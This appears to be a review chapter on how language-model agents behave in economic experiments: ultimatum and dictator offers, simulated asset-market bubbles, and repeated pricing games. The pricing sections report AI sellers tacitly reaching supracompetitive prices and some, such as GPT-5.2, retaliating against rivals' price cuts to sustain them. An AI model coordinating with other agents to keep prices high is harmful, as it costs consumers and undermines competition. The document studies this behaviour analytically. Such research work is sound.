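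Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew, which is further evidence against risk aversion. The newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were more cautious about gambles over larger sums, and in this game such caution would mean offering a larger share. The four models may have predicted that a responder would be less willing to refuse 20% of $10,000 than 20% of $10.

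Offers also depended on whose money was at stake. Llama 3.3 70B's offers were about 72 percentage points lower when it advised a human proposer than when it played for itself. Playing for itself against another AI, it had offered nearly everything. Since an agent has no use for money of its own, the offers it makes for itself are weak evidence of how it would bargain for a client.

Comparing a proposer's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games helps isolate the fear of rejection, because the responder in the dictator game has to take whatever the proposer gives. A proposer who gives nothing in the dictator game but 40% in the ultimatum game is avoiding rejection, while one who gives 40% in both is generous or following a norm. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games with ten models, and only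 five offered more when the responder could refuse. Risk aversion is a poor explanation of the other five models' offers, whatever reasons the models give. In the same study, four models were consistently more generous than people and two were consistently less generous, while for the other four the comparison varied with the stakes.

Some models also enforce fairness at their own expense, which an agreeable agent would not do. In *Outraged AI* (2025), GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models could pay to punish an unequal division of 30 units. They punished more often than people did and paid less attention to the cost. Punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then changed little as the split became more unequal. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, would accept almost any share in the ultimatum game, so language models do not all follow a fairness norm.

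Telling the proposer the chance that each offer will be accepted would separate fear of rejection from generosity more directly. Suppose the proposer is told in the prompt that responders always accept 40% or more and accept 20% half the time. With $10 to split, it earns a sure $6 by offering 40% and an average of $4 by offering 20%, so it should offer 40% whether it is risk-neutral or risk-averse. Risk avoidance can't explain why an agent would still offer 60%, because an offer of 40% is already certain to be accepted.

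## Simulated asset markets: prices compared with fundamental value

A share can be worth buying at a high price if someone else will pay more for it later. A trader's orders therefore depend on its beliefs about other traders as well as its attitude to risk. Simulated asset markets can help separate these two influences because agents often record price forecasts alongside their orders. In the markets studied so far, bubbles mostly reflect beliefs about future prices. Prices below fundamental value are harder to interpret, partly because ordinary risk aversion should barely lower the price in the most common design.

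### A share worth 14 in every round

The standard design is based on markets that Vernon Smith and two co-authors ran with human traders in 1988, in which prices rose far above value and then crashed. In a recent version, each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares and trades for 30 rounds. At the end of each round, each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After the last round, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. Traders cannot borrow cash or sell shares they do not own. They submit buy and sell orders in whole units, and a program sets the single price at which the most shares change hands.

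In the last round, a share brings in 14 plus an average dividend of 0.7. Someone who keeps 14 in cash also ends with 14.7, so a risk-neutral trader values the share at

(0.7 + 14) / 1.05 = 14.

One round earlier, the share will pay 0.7 on average and then be worth 14, so the same calculation applies to that round and to every round before it.

At a price of 14, the share and the cash have the same average payoff, but only the cash is safe. A risk-averse trader will therefore hold shares only at a lower price. Her discount should be largest at the start, when 30 uncertain dividends remain, and almost vanish by the end.

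This discount has a limit. If every remaining dividend is 0.4, a share held to the end with n rounds left is worth 14 − 6(1 − 1.05^(−n)). Below that price, buying a share beats keeping cash whatever happens, so even a very cautious trader should buy. If every remaining dividend is 1, the share is worth 14 + 6(1 − 1.05^(−n)), and anyone who pays more can profit only by reselling.

| Rounds left | Lowest price any caution can justify | Price with A = 0.1 | Highest price without resale |
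|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.39 | 12.62 | 18.61 |
| 20 | 10.26 | 13.21 | 17.74 |
| 10 | 11.68 | 13.65 | 16.32 |
| 1 | 13.71 | 13.97 | 14.29 |

The third column assumes identical traders who each keep four shares and have constant absolute risk aversion of 0.1 per unit of cash, which is extreme for someone who expects to finish with about 674 units. A trader with r = 0.5 over total final wealth would pay about 13.99 in the first round. An experimenter could hardly detect so little caution when orders are in whole units.

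### Six models and 342 people

A 2025 experiment in this market compared language-model traders with 342 people, who traded in 19 groups. The human groups' prices averaged 31.3 and reached 102, while prices for most of the models stayed much closer to 14. The prompt told agents to maximize their total earnings and to forecast prices up to ten rounds ahead, with a bonus for accuracy.

The forecasts make it possible to calculate what a share was worth to a risk-neutral trader who believed them. Such a trader would collect ten dividends and then sell at the forecast price F, so the share is worth

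0.7 · (1/1.05 + … + 1/1.05^10) + F/1.05^10 ≈ 5.41 + 0.614F.

The last column applies this formula to each model's average forecast.

| Model | Average price | Average forecast, ten rounds ahead | Value implied by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.43 | 14.55 | 14.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.65 | 15.13 | 14.69 |
| GPT-4o | 14.94 | 17.06 | 15.88 |
| Mistral Large | 15.17 | 17.76 | 16.31 |
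| GPT-3.5 | 16.48 | 25.28 | 20.92 |
| Grok 2 | 18.17 | 19.07 | 17.11 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet paid almost exactly what its forecasts justified. Grok 2 paid more, which is the opposite of caution. The other four paid less, as risk-averse traders would, but the smaller gaps are weak evidence because ten-round forecasts are possible only in the first 20 rounds, while the average prices cover the whole market.

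GPT-3.5 had the largest gap, and caution does not explain it well. Its forecasts for the current round averaged 17.98, about 1.5 above the actual price. A cautious trader has no reason to mispredict the current price, so GPT-3.5 probably did not connect its forecasts to its orders. Its market price rose steadily and never crashed.

Gemini 1.5 Pro looks most like a risk-averse trader. Its price started below 14, recovered as redemption approached, and averaged close to what A = 0.1 predicts. But the price fell as low as 7, and no risk attitude justifies a price below 9.39 in any round, so at least part of the discount was an error.

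Agents running on the same model also varied less than people did and tended to finish with similar portfolios, especially in the GPT-4o markets. This similarity affects how well a price reflects one model's behavior, because the price in a varied group depends on which traders are most eager to hold the shares.

### Bubbles in markets with 14 models

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) used the same dividends, interest rate and redemption value but shortened the market to 20 rounds. In the prompt, they described each agent as a rational, profit-maximizing participant and stated that the share was always worth exactly 14. The average price across all markets still rose above 14 and then fell back.

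The measure of mispricing was the average squared gap between the price and the fundamental value of 14. Its square root gives the typical gap in units of cash. Single-model markets had 20 agents, and mixed markets had 12 agents from each of two models.

| Model | Squared gap, single-model | Typical gap, single-model | Squared gap, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 10.7 | 99.8 |
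| GPT-4o mini | 106.0 | 10.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 7.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 5.3 | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.3 | 5.2 | 29.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.6 | 2.9 | 15.4 |
| Grok 3 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Cogito v2 671B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
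| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 2.0 |

The average price path describes most of these models poorly. Six of the 14 models kept prices within about half a unit of the fundamental value of 14, while a few produced large bubbles. Even the worst model's prices were closer to fundamental value than those of people in the 2025 experiment, whose average price and spread imply a squared gap of about 570.

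For the first six models in the table, the typical gap between price and fundamental value is wider than any risk attitude can justify, unless traders expect to resell. In a 20-round market, a share held to redemption can be worth at most 17.74, so a trader who paid 24 either expected to resell it or made a mistake.

Near-perfect prices also need careful interpretation. In the single-model markets of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, the agents' portfolios were identical, which suggests that they hardly traded. When no orders match, the program reports the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers as the price. These agents may have agreed on the value of a share, but they did not have to correct anyone else's mistakes.

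In mixed markets, pairing DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o mini produced much less mispricing than GPT-4o mini did alone. In other pairings, mispricing was as large as it was for the more bubble-prone model alone. Prices nearly matched fundamental value when Llama 3.3 traded by itself, but the squared gap between them was 8.3 when it traded in mixed markets.

### Forecasts that follow the trend

Ouyang and Sui found that agents extrapolated from recent prices. When the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, agents forecast a ten-round return about 4.4 points higher, with other recent returns held constant. The share's value never changed, so they should have expected a price above 14 to fall before redemption.

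Extrapolating prices over a round or two may have been sensible, though. The price tended to rise in the round after buy orders exceeded sell orders, so a trader who expected a rise to continue briefly could be right.

An agent whose ten-round forecast was 10 percentage points higher was also about 2 points more likely to be a net buyer. Ouyang and Sui describe this link as tighter than in human investors, but it leaves much of the trading unexplained. With forecasts held constant, agents were about 3 points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above their average purchase price. The purchase price does not affect a share's future payouts, so neither beliefs nor risk aversion over final wealth easily explains this pattern.

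The agents' written plans also suggest a resale motive. DeepSeek, acting as a judge, scored the plans from 0 to 1 on 20 themes. When the share traded above 14, scores were 0.20 higher for expecting to resell at a higher price and 0.18 higher for following trends. However, the judge was shown the market price and the share's value, which may have biased it toward finding bubble reasoning in bubble rounds.

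In a stronger test, Ouyang and Sui changed every agent's prompt by adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged one theme. Without this instruction, the outcome, apparently the average price, was 16.96.

| Theme | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Following trends instead of news | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Believing that "this time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
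| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

An instruction encouraging loss aversion brought the price almost exactly to the risk-neutral benchmark. A price of 14 therefore does not prove that the agents are risk neutral, because optimism about resale and loss aversion can cancel out. Comparing the agents' forecasts with and without this instruction would show whether it also changed their beliefs. Discouraging loss aversion made little difference, which suggests that the agents had little of it by default.

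### Why the same models gave different results

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o took part in both experiments, with very different results.

| | 2025 experiment | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gap, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 18.46 |
| Squared gap, GPT-4o | 0.79 | 27.60 |
| Rounds | 30 | 20 |
| Prompt states that the share's value is 14 | No, only the redemption price | Yes |
| Prices shown to agents | Full history | Last three rounds |
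| Limits on order prices | Yes, around the last price | None beyond a positive whole number |

The average prices and spreads reported in 2025 imply slightly larger squared gaps, of about 1.4 and 1.6, but the results still conflict. The mix of models cannot explain the conflict, since each of these markets used a single model. Stating the share's value in the prompt should have reduced mispricing, not increased it.

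The shorter price history is a more plausible cause. An agent that sees only three rising prices may give the trend more weight than one that also sees the earlier prices near 14. The 2025 prompt also warned agents twice that shares bought above 14 near the end might be redeemed at a loss. Limits on order prices may have slowed the models' bubbles, but prices in human markets reached 102 even though orders had to be within 20% of the last price. Differences between versions sold under the same model name, or chance in a small number of markets, could also contribute. Running one fixed model version under both prompts, then swapping one feature at a time, would identify the cause.

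### Markets made only of forecasts

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, removed buying and selling altogether. In their market, which copies a 2008 experiment with people, six agents forecast the next price for 50 rounds. A program then sets the current price at

(average forecast + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% the interest rate. The fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. Agents earn money only for accurate forecasts and never own a share, so a dislike of risky shares cannot affect the price. Any bubble must come from the forecasts.

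Four of the 15 models (o3-mini, o3, Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think) formed bubbles in every run, with prices above 300 for at least three rounds. People formed them in five of six markets. Prices stayed at or very near 60 with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), an earlier study of similar markets, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also varied less than people.

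A high forecast can be correct. If everyone expects the gap between the price and the fundamental value of 60 to grow by 5% a round, their forecasts come true until the price hits the experiment's hidden cap. Most of o3's bubbles did not grow significantly faster than this 5% rate, but all of o3-mini's did, which means its agents extrapolated more aggressively than self-fulfilling forecasts required.

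Accurate models can also join a bubble once others start one. Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets with six different models. Only two of the models formed bubbles by themselves, but about half of the markets had one. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, each placed in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, first forecast 60 and then followed the trend. Gemini 3 Flash earned an average of 535.5 per round, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen agents in its market. It would have earned nothing by staying at 60 once the price was more than 7 away from that forecast.

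These models' accurate prices in their own markets may partly reflect recall of the original experiment. When asked about the instructions, both models could identify the experiment they came from, but neither could give the height of the bubbles in the human markets.

### When the price is too low

A low price can come from caution or from pessimistic forecasts, and the two can't be distinguished from the price alone. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) induced pessimism directly. Their agents, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded an asset whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the commentary was neutral, every order the agents placed pushed the price toward the value they were shown.

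Ross and colleagues then told every agent, through added commentary, that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and that it should trade on a lower estimate. Agents sold already underpriced shares, and only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction. The resulting discount came from the false information rather than from caution.

In human markets, the same type of subject can produce either a discount or a premium. Crockett, Duffy and Izhakian (2018) found that an asset sold below its risk-neutral value when people had a reason to use it to even out their cash over time, and that risk aversion could explain this discount. Without that reason, the asset sold above its expected value.

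Prices may also fail to reflect caution if cautious agents stop trading. In pilot runs for *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agents with a low risk tolerance in their prompts mostly kept their money out of the market. The experimenters dropped these agents, so the prices in the main experiment came only from agents with medium or high risk tolerance.

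The standard market would measure risk attitudes better if it lasted one round and the redemption price were 4 or 24 with equal chance, instead of a certain 14. A share would still be worth 14 to a risk-neutral trader, and nobody could resell it, so forecasts of later prices would not matter. If all traders had r = 0.5 over their total wealth and kept their four shares, the price would be about 12.8. Asking each agent for the average redemption price before it trades would identify those that had miscalculated it.

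## Repeated pricing games: high prices without an instruction to collude

Two sellers that compete round after round both earn more if neither undercuts the other. Language-model agents often reach high prices without any instruction to cooperate, and some of their written plans include avoiding price wars. The high prices could reflect caution about risk, but a patient, risk-neutral seller that expected retaliation would also avoid undercutting.

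The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer. They ran their main experiment on GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, and the August 2026 version of the paper includes a replication with GPT-5.2.

### The market and the agents

Two firms sell similar products that each cost $1 to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

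q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units and earns (p₁ − 1) · q₁. The final 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. The 0.25 measures how different the products are, and a smaller number would make customers quicker to switch to the cheaper one. The formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
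|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47, the one-shot equilibrium | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge $1.92, the monopoly price | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| First firm undercuts to $1.66, second stays at $1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

A firm that undercuts the monopoly price gains 7.4 in that round. In each later round at the competitive price, it earns 11.5 less than it would at the monopoly price, so even one round of price war loses the firm more than it gained.

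The agents did not know the demand formula. Each saw its production cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 rounds of history showing both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. It also saw two notes it had written in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights. It then wrote its reasoning, updated the notes and set a price. The prompt did not mention that the rival was a computer program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

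Fish and colleagues first checked which models could price well without a competitor. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, while GPT-3.5, two Claude models and Llama 2 failed. Two of the three Claude 2.1 runs ended early because the model refused to give pricing advice that might exploit consumers. GPT-4 did worse without the notes, finding the monopoly price in six of 12 later runs without them, compared with all 12 runs with them.

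### Two prompts, two price levels

Both prompts in the main experiment made long-run profit the agent's top priority and encouraged it to explore pricing strategies. The first, here called the profit prompt, added an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, added a suggestion to try risky or aggressive options to gather data, a statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and advice to settle on a strategy only once the agent was confident in it.

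Fish and colleagues gave both firms the same prompt and tested each prompt in 21 runs of 300 rounds. To check that the results were not due to the size of the numbers, they multiplied all prices and costs by 1, 3.2 or 10, then converted the results back.

Prices over the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level under both prompts. They were much higher under the profit prompt, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose, and profits came close to the monopoly maximum. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price was $1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

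When asked whether charging less than a competitor usually sells more, new agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the undercutting prompt did not supply information they lacked. The prompts changed what the agents emphasized, but the comparison cannot show which phrase was responsible. One prompt warned against unprofitable actions and the other invited risky ones, so instructions about caution might explain part of the price difference.

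### Checks on the result

Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied randomly from round to round, when one firm had a better product, and when one firm used the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt. In the last case, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival.

A further 12 runs changed the undercutting prompt's goal to maximizing profit over many periods while recognizing that profit received sooner is always preferable. This had almost no effect:

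| | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | $1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | $1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, same prompt with earlier profit preferred | $1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | $1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly | $1.92 | 33.8 |

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort 21 times with the profit prompt. It also charged supracompetitive prices, averaging $1.79. Each firm earned an average of 27.2 per round, but would have earned 32.5 if both had charged $1.79 in every run. Some pairs must therefore have charged prices that were far apart or far from the average.

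In a smaller replication, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) ran GPT-5.2 with the same prompt in eight sessions of 100 rounds. In two sessions, prices settled between the competitive and monopoly levels, and the firms earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In another, prices settled at about $2.56, far above the monopoly price, and the firms earned 0.61 times the competitive profit. Prices settled at low levels in two sessions and were still falling at the end of two others. In the remaining session, the firms charged very different prices. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, but the difference was not statistically significant.

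A high price can therefore simply be a mistake. Two firms charging $2.56 would both earn more by cutting their prices, even if each knew the other would match every cut.

### Implanting a worry about price wars

To find out why GPT-4 kept prices high, Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and searched for the phrases "price war" and "pricing war", which appeared in 239 of them. A program that compares meanings classified 221 of the 239 as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from runs with the profit prompt, where prices were higher.

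As with the bidders' plans, this correlation does not show that the stated worry caused the choice. The researchers therefore developed a method they call implantation, which works as follows:

1. Reset a completed run to the start of an early round, keeping the same market history.
2. Replace one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erase its insights.
3. Ask the model for a price and compare it with the price it set in the original run.

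Fish and colleagues implanted each of three sentences for both agents in all 42 runs and in each of rounds 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 new prices. One sentence was advice to avoid drastic price drops "to prevent a price war and potential loss in profit". The implanted sentences raised prices by an average of 3.9 cents, with increases of 5.8 cents in runs with the undercutting prompt and 2.0 cents in runs with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues interpret the smaller effect as a sign that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars.

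Four sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 3.8 cents across 4,032 tests, whereas the other kind of test raised them. Both kinds of test erased the agent's insights, so the erasure alone cannot explain the difference.

Implanting sentences in the plans shows that the plans' content affects the next price, but not that worry about price wars caused the effect. All three sentences also advised against large or constant price cuts, and an agent could follow that advice without any view about retaliation. GPT-4 agents in second-price auctions followed even false advice about how much to bid. A useful control would implant the same advice with a different reason, such as "avoid drastic price drops because customers distrust them". If that sentence raised prices as much, the advice would be enough to explain the effect.

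The implanted sentence also replaced the agent's existing plan. In the early rounds, that plan was often to try a new price, so part of the increase may come from canceling planned cuts. This could also explain why the effect was larger with the undercutting prompt.

The method also does not measure how much of the original price increase came from worries about price wars. Only about one sentence in 370 mentioned them. The test covered a single round. Over more rounds, the effect could grow if each agent responded to the other's higher price, or fade as the agents rewrote their plans.

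### Do the agents punish price cuts?

A worry about price wars is justified only if rivals retaliate. Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation by estimating how a firm's price depends on both firms' prices in the previous round:

price now = constant + γ · own last price + δ · rival's last price.

A positive δ means that a firm tends to lower its price after its rival does, and a positive γ means that the reduction lasts for several rounds. With the profit prompt, δ was 0.10 and γ was 0.48. With the undercutting prompt, δ was 0.02 and γ was 0.28. Fish and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment. It was stronger with the profit prompt, which also produced higher prices.

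But a seller that is not trying to punish rivals would show the same pattern, because the most profitable reply to a price cut in the current round is usually to cut one's own price too. Tran and Yu calculate that, between the competitive and monopoly prices in this market, a seller that cares only about current profit would match about 36–44% of a rival's cut. GPT-4's estimated response under the profit prompt is only 10%.

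The rival's estimated response would also be too weak to deter undercutting. Suppose one firm cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.66 for a single round and its rival responds as the regression predicts. The rival's price falls by less than 3 cents in the next round and then recovers. The rival's lower prices cost the undercutter about 2.6 in total, compared with its immediate gain of 7.4. But the estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and GPT-4 might have reacted more strongly to a large cut.

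Tran and Yu tested this directly, but with other models. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round, and compared the rival's next prices with those in the original market. They used the same random seeds in both where possible, so that the cut would be the main difference.

GPT-5.2 matched its rival's price cut in full, while a seller maximizing current profit would have followed only 37% of it. The response was just as strong in repeat tests of the two sessions with profitable high prices. In one of them, a 10% cut would have gained the seller that made it 18% of a round's competitive profit if the rival had ignored it, but the rival's matching cut turned that gain into a loss. The size of the response is stronger evidence of punishment than this loss, because cuts also lost money against a version of the model told to ignore future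 profit.

Two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, priced near the competitive level and did not punish price cuts. When gpt-oss-20b was told that only current profit counted, its δ was 0.21, twice GPT-4's. A positive δ is therefore poor evidence of punishment.

The agents' responses also did not reliably indicate whether they would retaliate against price cuts. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Other models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but followed price cuts no more than a profit-maximizing seller would.

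### Low bids in a repeated auction

Fish and colleagues found that wording had a similar effect in auctions. In March 2024, two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in 300 first-price auctions. The item was worth the same amount to both agents, and its value stayed the same in every round. A coin toss decided ties. After each round, the winner learned the lowest bid that would have won, and the loser learned the winning bid.

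Both prompts asked for long-run profit and suggested trying risky or aggressive options. One added that lower bids lead to lower payments, and the other that higher bids are more likely to win. Each prompt was run 12 times.

| Prompt emphasizes | Average profit per bidder | Average winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| Lower payments | 0.115v | 0.77v |
| Better chance of winning | 0.006v | 0.99v |

The last column follows from the profits. The two bidders' combined profit equals v minus the winning bid, so an average profit of 0.115v each means the winner paid 0.77v on average.

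Both bidders here have the same value, v, unlike in the earlier private-value auctions, so competition should drive their bids up to v. If both bid less than v, either can win for certain by bidding slightly more than the other.

Risk aversion makes raising the bid more attractive. Suppose the item is worth $1 and both agents bid 77 cents. Each has an even chance of earning 23 cents, or 11.5 cents on average. An agent that bid 78 cents instead would earn a sure 22 cents. A risk-neutral agent would prefer the sure amount, and a risk-averse one would prefer it even more. In a single auction, bids far below value are therefore evidence against risk aversion.

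Over many rounds, low bids can make sense for an agent that expects a higher bid to start a bidding war. The agents may also have been slow to discover that a higher bid would be more profitable. Fish and colleagues did not use implantation in the auctions, so their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

In the pricing experiment, only one of the two prompts invited risky options, so that invitation could explain the difference in results. Both auction prompts contained the invitation, and profits still differed by a factor of almost 20. A change of emphasis can therefore have a large effect even when the prompt's advice about risk stays the same.

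### Is avoiding a price war a sign of risk aversion?

An agent that doesn't undercut its rival may be risk-averse or patient, may correctly predict how the rival will respond, or may be repeating business advice from its training text. These explanations can overlap. For example, a patient agent has a reason to hold its price only if it also expects its rival to retaliate.

Even substantial risk aversion would explain little of the reluctance to undercut in this market, though it should make sellers more cautious when retaliation is uncertain. Suppose undercutting the monopoly price might start a price war, with three rounds at the competitive price before both firms return to the monopoly price. Ignoring discounting, a risk-neutral seller should undercut if the chance of a war is below 22%. A seller with r = 0.5 who judges each round's profit separately should undercut only if that chance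 is below 19%. If she applies the same r to her total profit over 300 rounds, which fits the goal of long-run profit, the threshold is almost exactly 22% again, because one price war is a small part of the total.

Caution can also favor a lower price. A firm that charges $1.92 while its rival charges $1.66 earns 20.0, less than it would earn if both charged the competitive price, so a cautious agent has reason to cut its price first.

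Collie (2022), in *CRRA utility and the sustainability of cooperation in infinitely-repeated games*, proved that concave utility can lower the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation, such as a high price, in symmetric repeated games. In this duopoly, though, raising r from 0 to 0.5 lowers that minimum only from 0.39 to 0.36. The experiments with people that Collie cites also don't show that risk-averse players cooperate more. One found that they cooperated less, and three found no relationship.

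**Patience** has better support. Tran and Yu told GPT-5.2 that profit in future rounds did not count, and its prices fell to the competitive level. They also restarted one of the profitable high-price sessions with the same history and notes but with current profit as the goal. The rival then matched about 40% of a price cut, as a seller maximizing current profit would, even though its notes contained a plan to match cuts in full. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a patient agent paired with one focused on the short term settled at $1.65, below the collusive benchmark of $1.80.

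The discounting prompt did not lower GPT-4's prices, but this is weak evidence against patience as the explanation for them. The prompt described earlier profit as preferable without specifying by how much. A seller that valued the next round's profit at 90% of the current round's would fit that description and could still have good reason to keep prices high.

A correct forecast of the rival's behavior explains GPT-5.2's two profitable high-price sessions reasonably well, since the rival did match price cuts and cutting did not pay. For GPT-4, the weak response in the regression suggests that the agents may have overestimated the danger of cutting prices. A forced-cut test would settle this, but nobody has published one for GPT-4.

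If the agents were drawing on **business advice learned from text**, that advice would appear even where it does not apply. Fish and colleagues sorted sentences from the agents' plans into 20 groups, one of which centered on reducing production costs, which the agents could not do. GPT-4 also wrote about price wars more often when the prompt expressed a preference for early profit, although such a preference gives an agent less reason to worry about them. Both results suggest that general business language influenced its plans. Such advice explains GPT-5.2's behavior less well, because that model stopped matching price cuts in full when future profit no longer counted.

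A direct test of risk aversion would need a larger gamble and a stated chance of retaliation. For example, an agent could keep its price and earn 100 in total, or undercut its rival and earn 200, or nothing if the rival retaliates. A risk-neutral agent should undercut if the chance of retaliation is below 50%, and an agent with r = 0.5 only if it is below 29%. An agent that refuses to undercut even when the chance is zero is following a habit or advice rather than avoiding risk.

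### Whether high prices alone are collusion

Researchers disagree about whether these results count as collusion. Fish and colleagues use a broad definition from Abada and co-authors (2024), in which algorithmic collusion means supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without human design. The outcomes under both GPT-4 prompts meet that definition. Tran and Yu count high prices as a cartel only if rivals enforce them by responding to price cuts in a way that makes cutting unprofitable.

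The dispute began with Q-learning programs, an older kind of pricing program that learns by trial and error and keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. In 2020, Calvano and co-authors found that pairs of these programs reached high prices in the market that Fish and colleagues later adopted. When the experimenters forced one program to undercut, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price. Calvano and co-authors interpreted this response as punishment for undercutting.

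Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the pattern in 1,024 pairs but questioned whether it showed punishment. A forced price increase triggered the same drop and recovery as a price cut. The standard one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, as a punishment scheme would require, but the best available deviation raised profit by an average of 17.5%. The programs kept prices high because they never tried that profitable deviation.

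*Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes "genuine" collusion, in which reward and punishment sustain the high prices, from "spurious" collusion, in which the programs have merely failed to find a profitable way to undercut each other.

High prices and profits alone do not establish that agents would punish a rival for undercutting. Tran and Yu trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against one of two scripted rivals. One rival copied the model's last price, and the other repeatedly undercut it. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. In the first training run with each rival, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But the pair trained against the copying rival did not respond to a 10% price cut, so undercutting was profitable. The pair trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, which made undercutting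 unprofitable. That enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs.

"Collusion" also has a legal meaning. Competition law targets agreements, and these agents made none. For this reason, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, although they too found prices above the competitive level. They note that an agent may choose not to undercut its rival, even when doing so would be profitable, because it expects the cut to lower the rival's future prices. This expectation can keep prices high even if it is wrong.

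The choice of definition affects what a regulator should do. If agents punish price cuts, a firm that cuts its price to compete will lose money. If they have only misjudged demand or overestimated the danger of a price war, a better-informed seller could undercut them and profit. GPT-5.2's two profitable high-price sessions are closer to the first case, while GPT-4's high prices could fit either.

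## How rivals, information and software design change those prices

High prices arise easily when the sellers are two copies of one model with the same goal and the same view of the market. Competing firms usually differ in their software, their data and how far ahead they plan. Several experiments have changed these conditions one at a time. Prices usually fell when the sellers differed in patience or data, and when agents saw only summaries of past play. Adding sellers had a less consistent effect. None of the experiments appears to have changed the agents' attitude to risk, so they provide only indirect evidence about caution.

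### Patience and data access

The earlier threshold for keeping a high price assumed that rivals notice every undercut. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Jussi Keppo and three co-authors replace this with a probability ρ that the rival detects an undercut. With C, D and N again standing for a seller's profit per round from a shared high price, from undercutting and from competition, she keeps the high price only if her discount factor satisfies

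δ ≥ (D − C) / [D − C + ρ(C − N)].

Both sellers must meet this condition, so one impatient seller is enough to rule out the high price. If one seller has poor data, ρ falls and the other is more tempted to undercut.

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions in the duopoly described earlier, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. Most agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025. The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents a factor of 0. In the data-access test, one agent could not see its rival's past prices. Each condition had ten runs. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

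| Pair | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Patient agent and smaller patient agent (14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | 21% |
| Patient agent and myopic agent | $1.62 | 10% |
| Agent with full data and agent with only its own | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two myopic agents | $1.47 | 0% |

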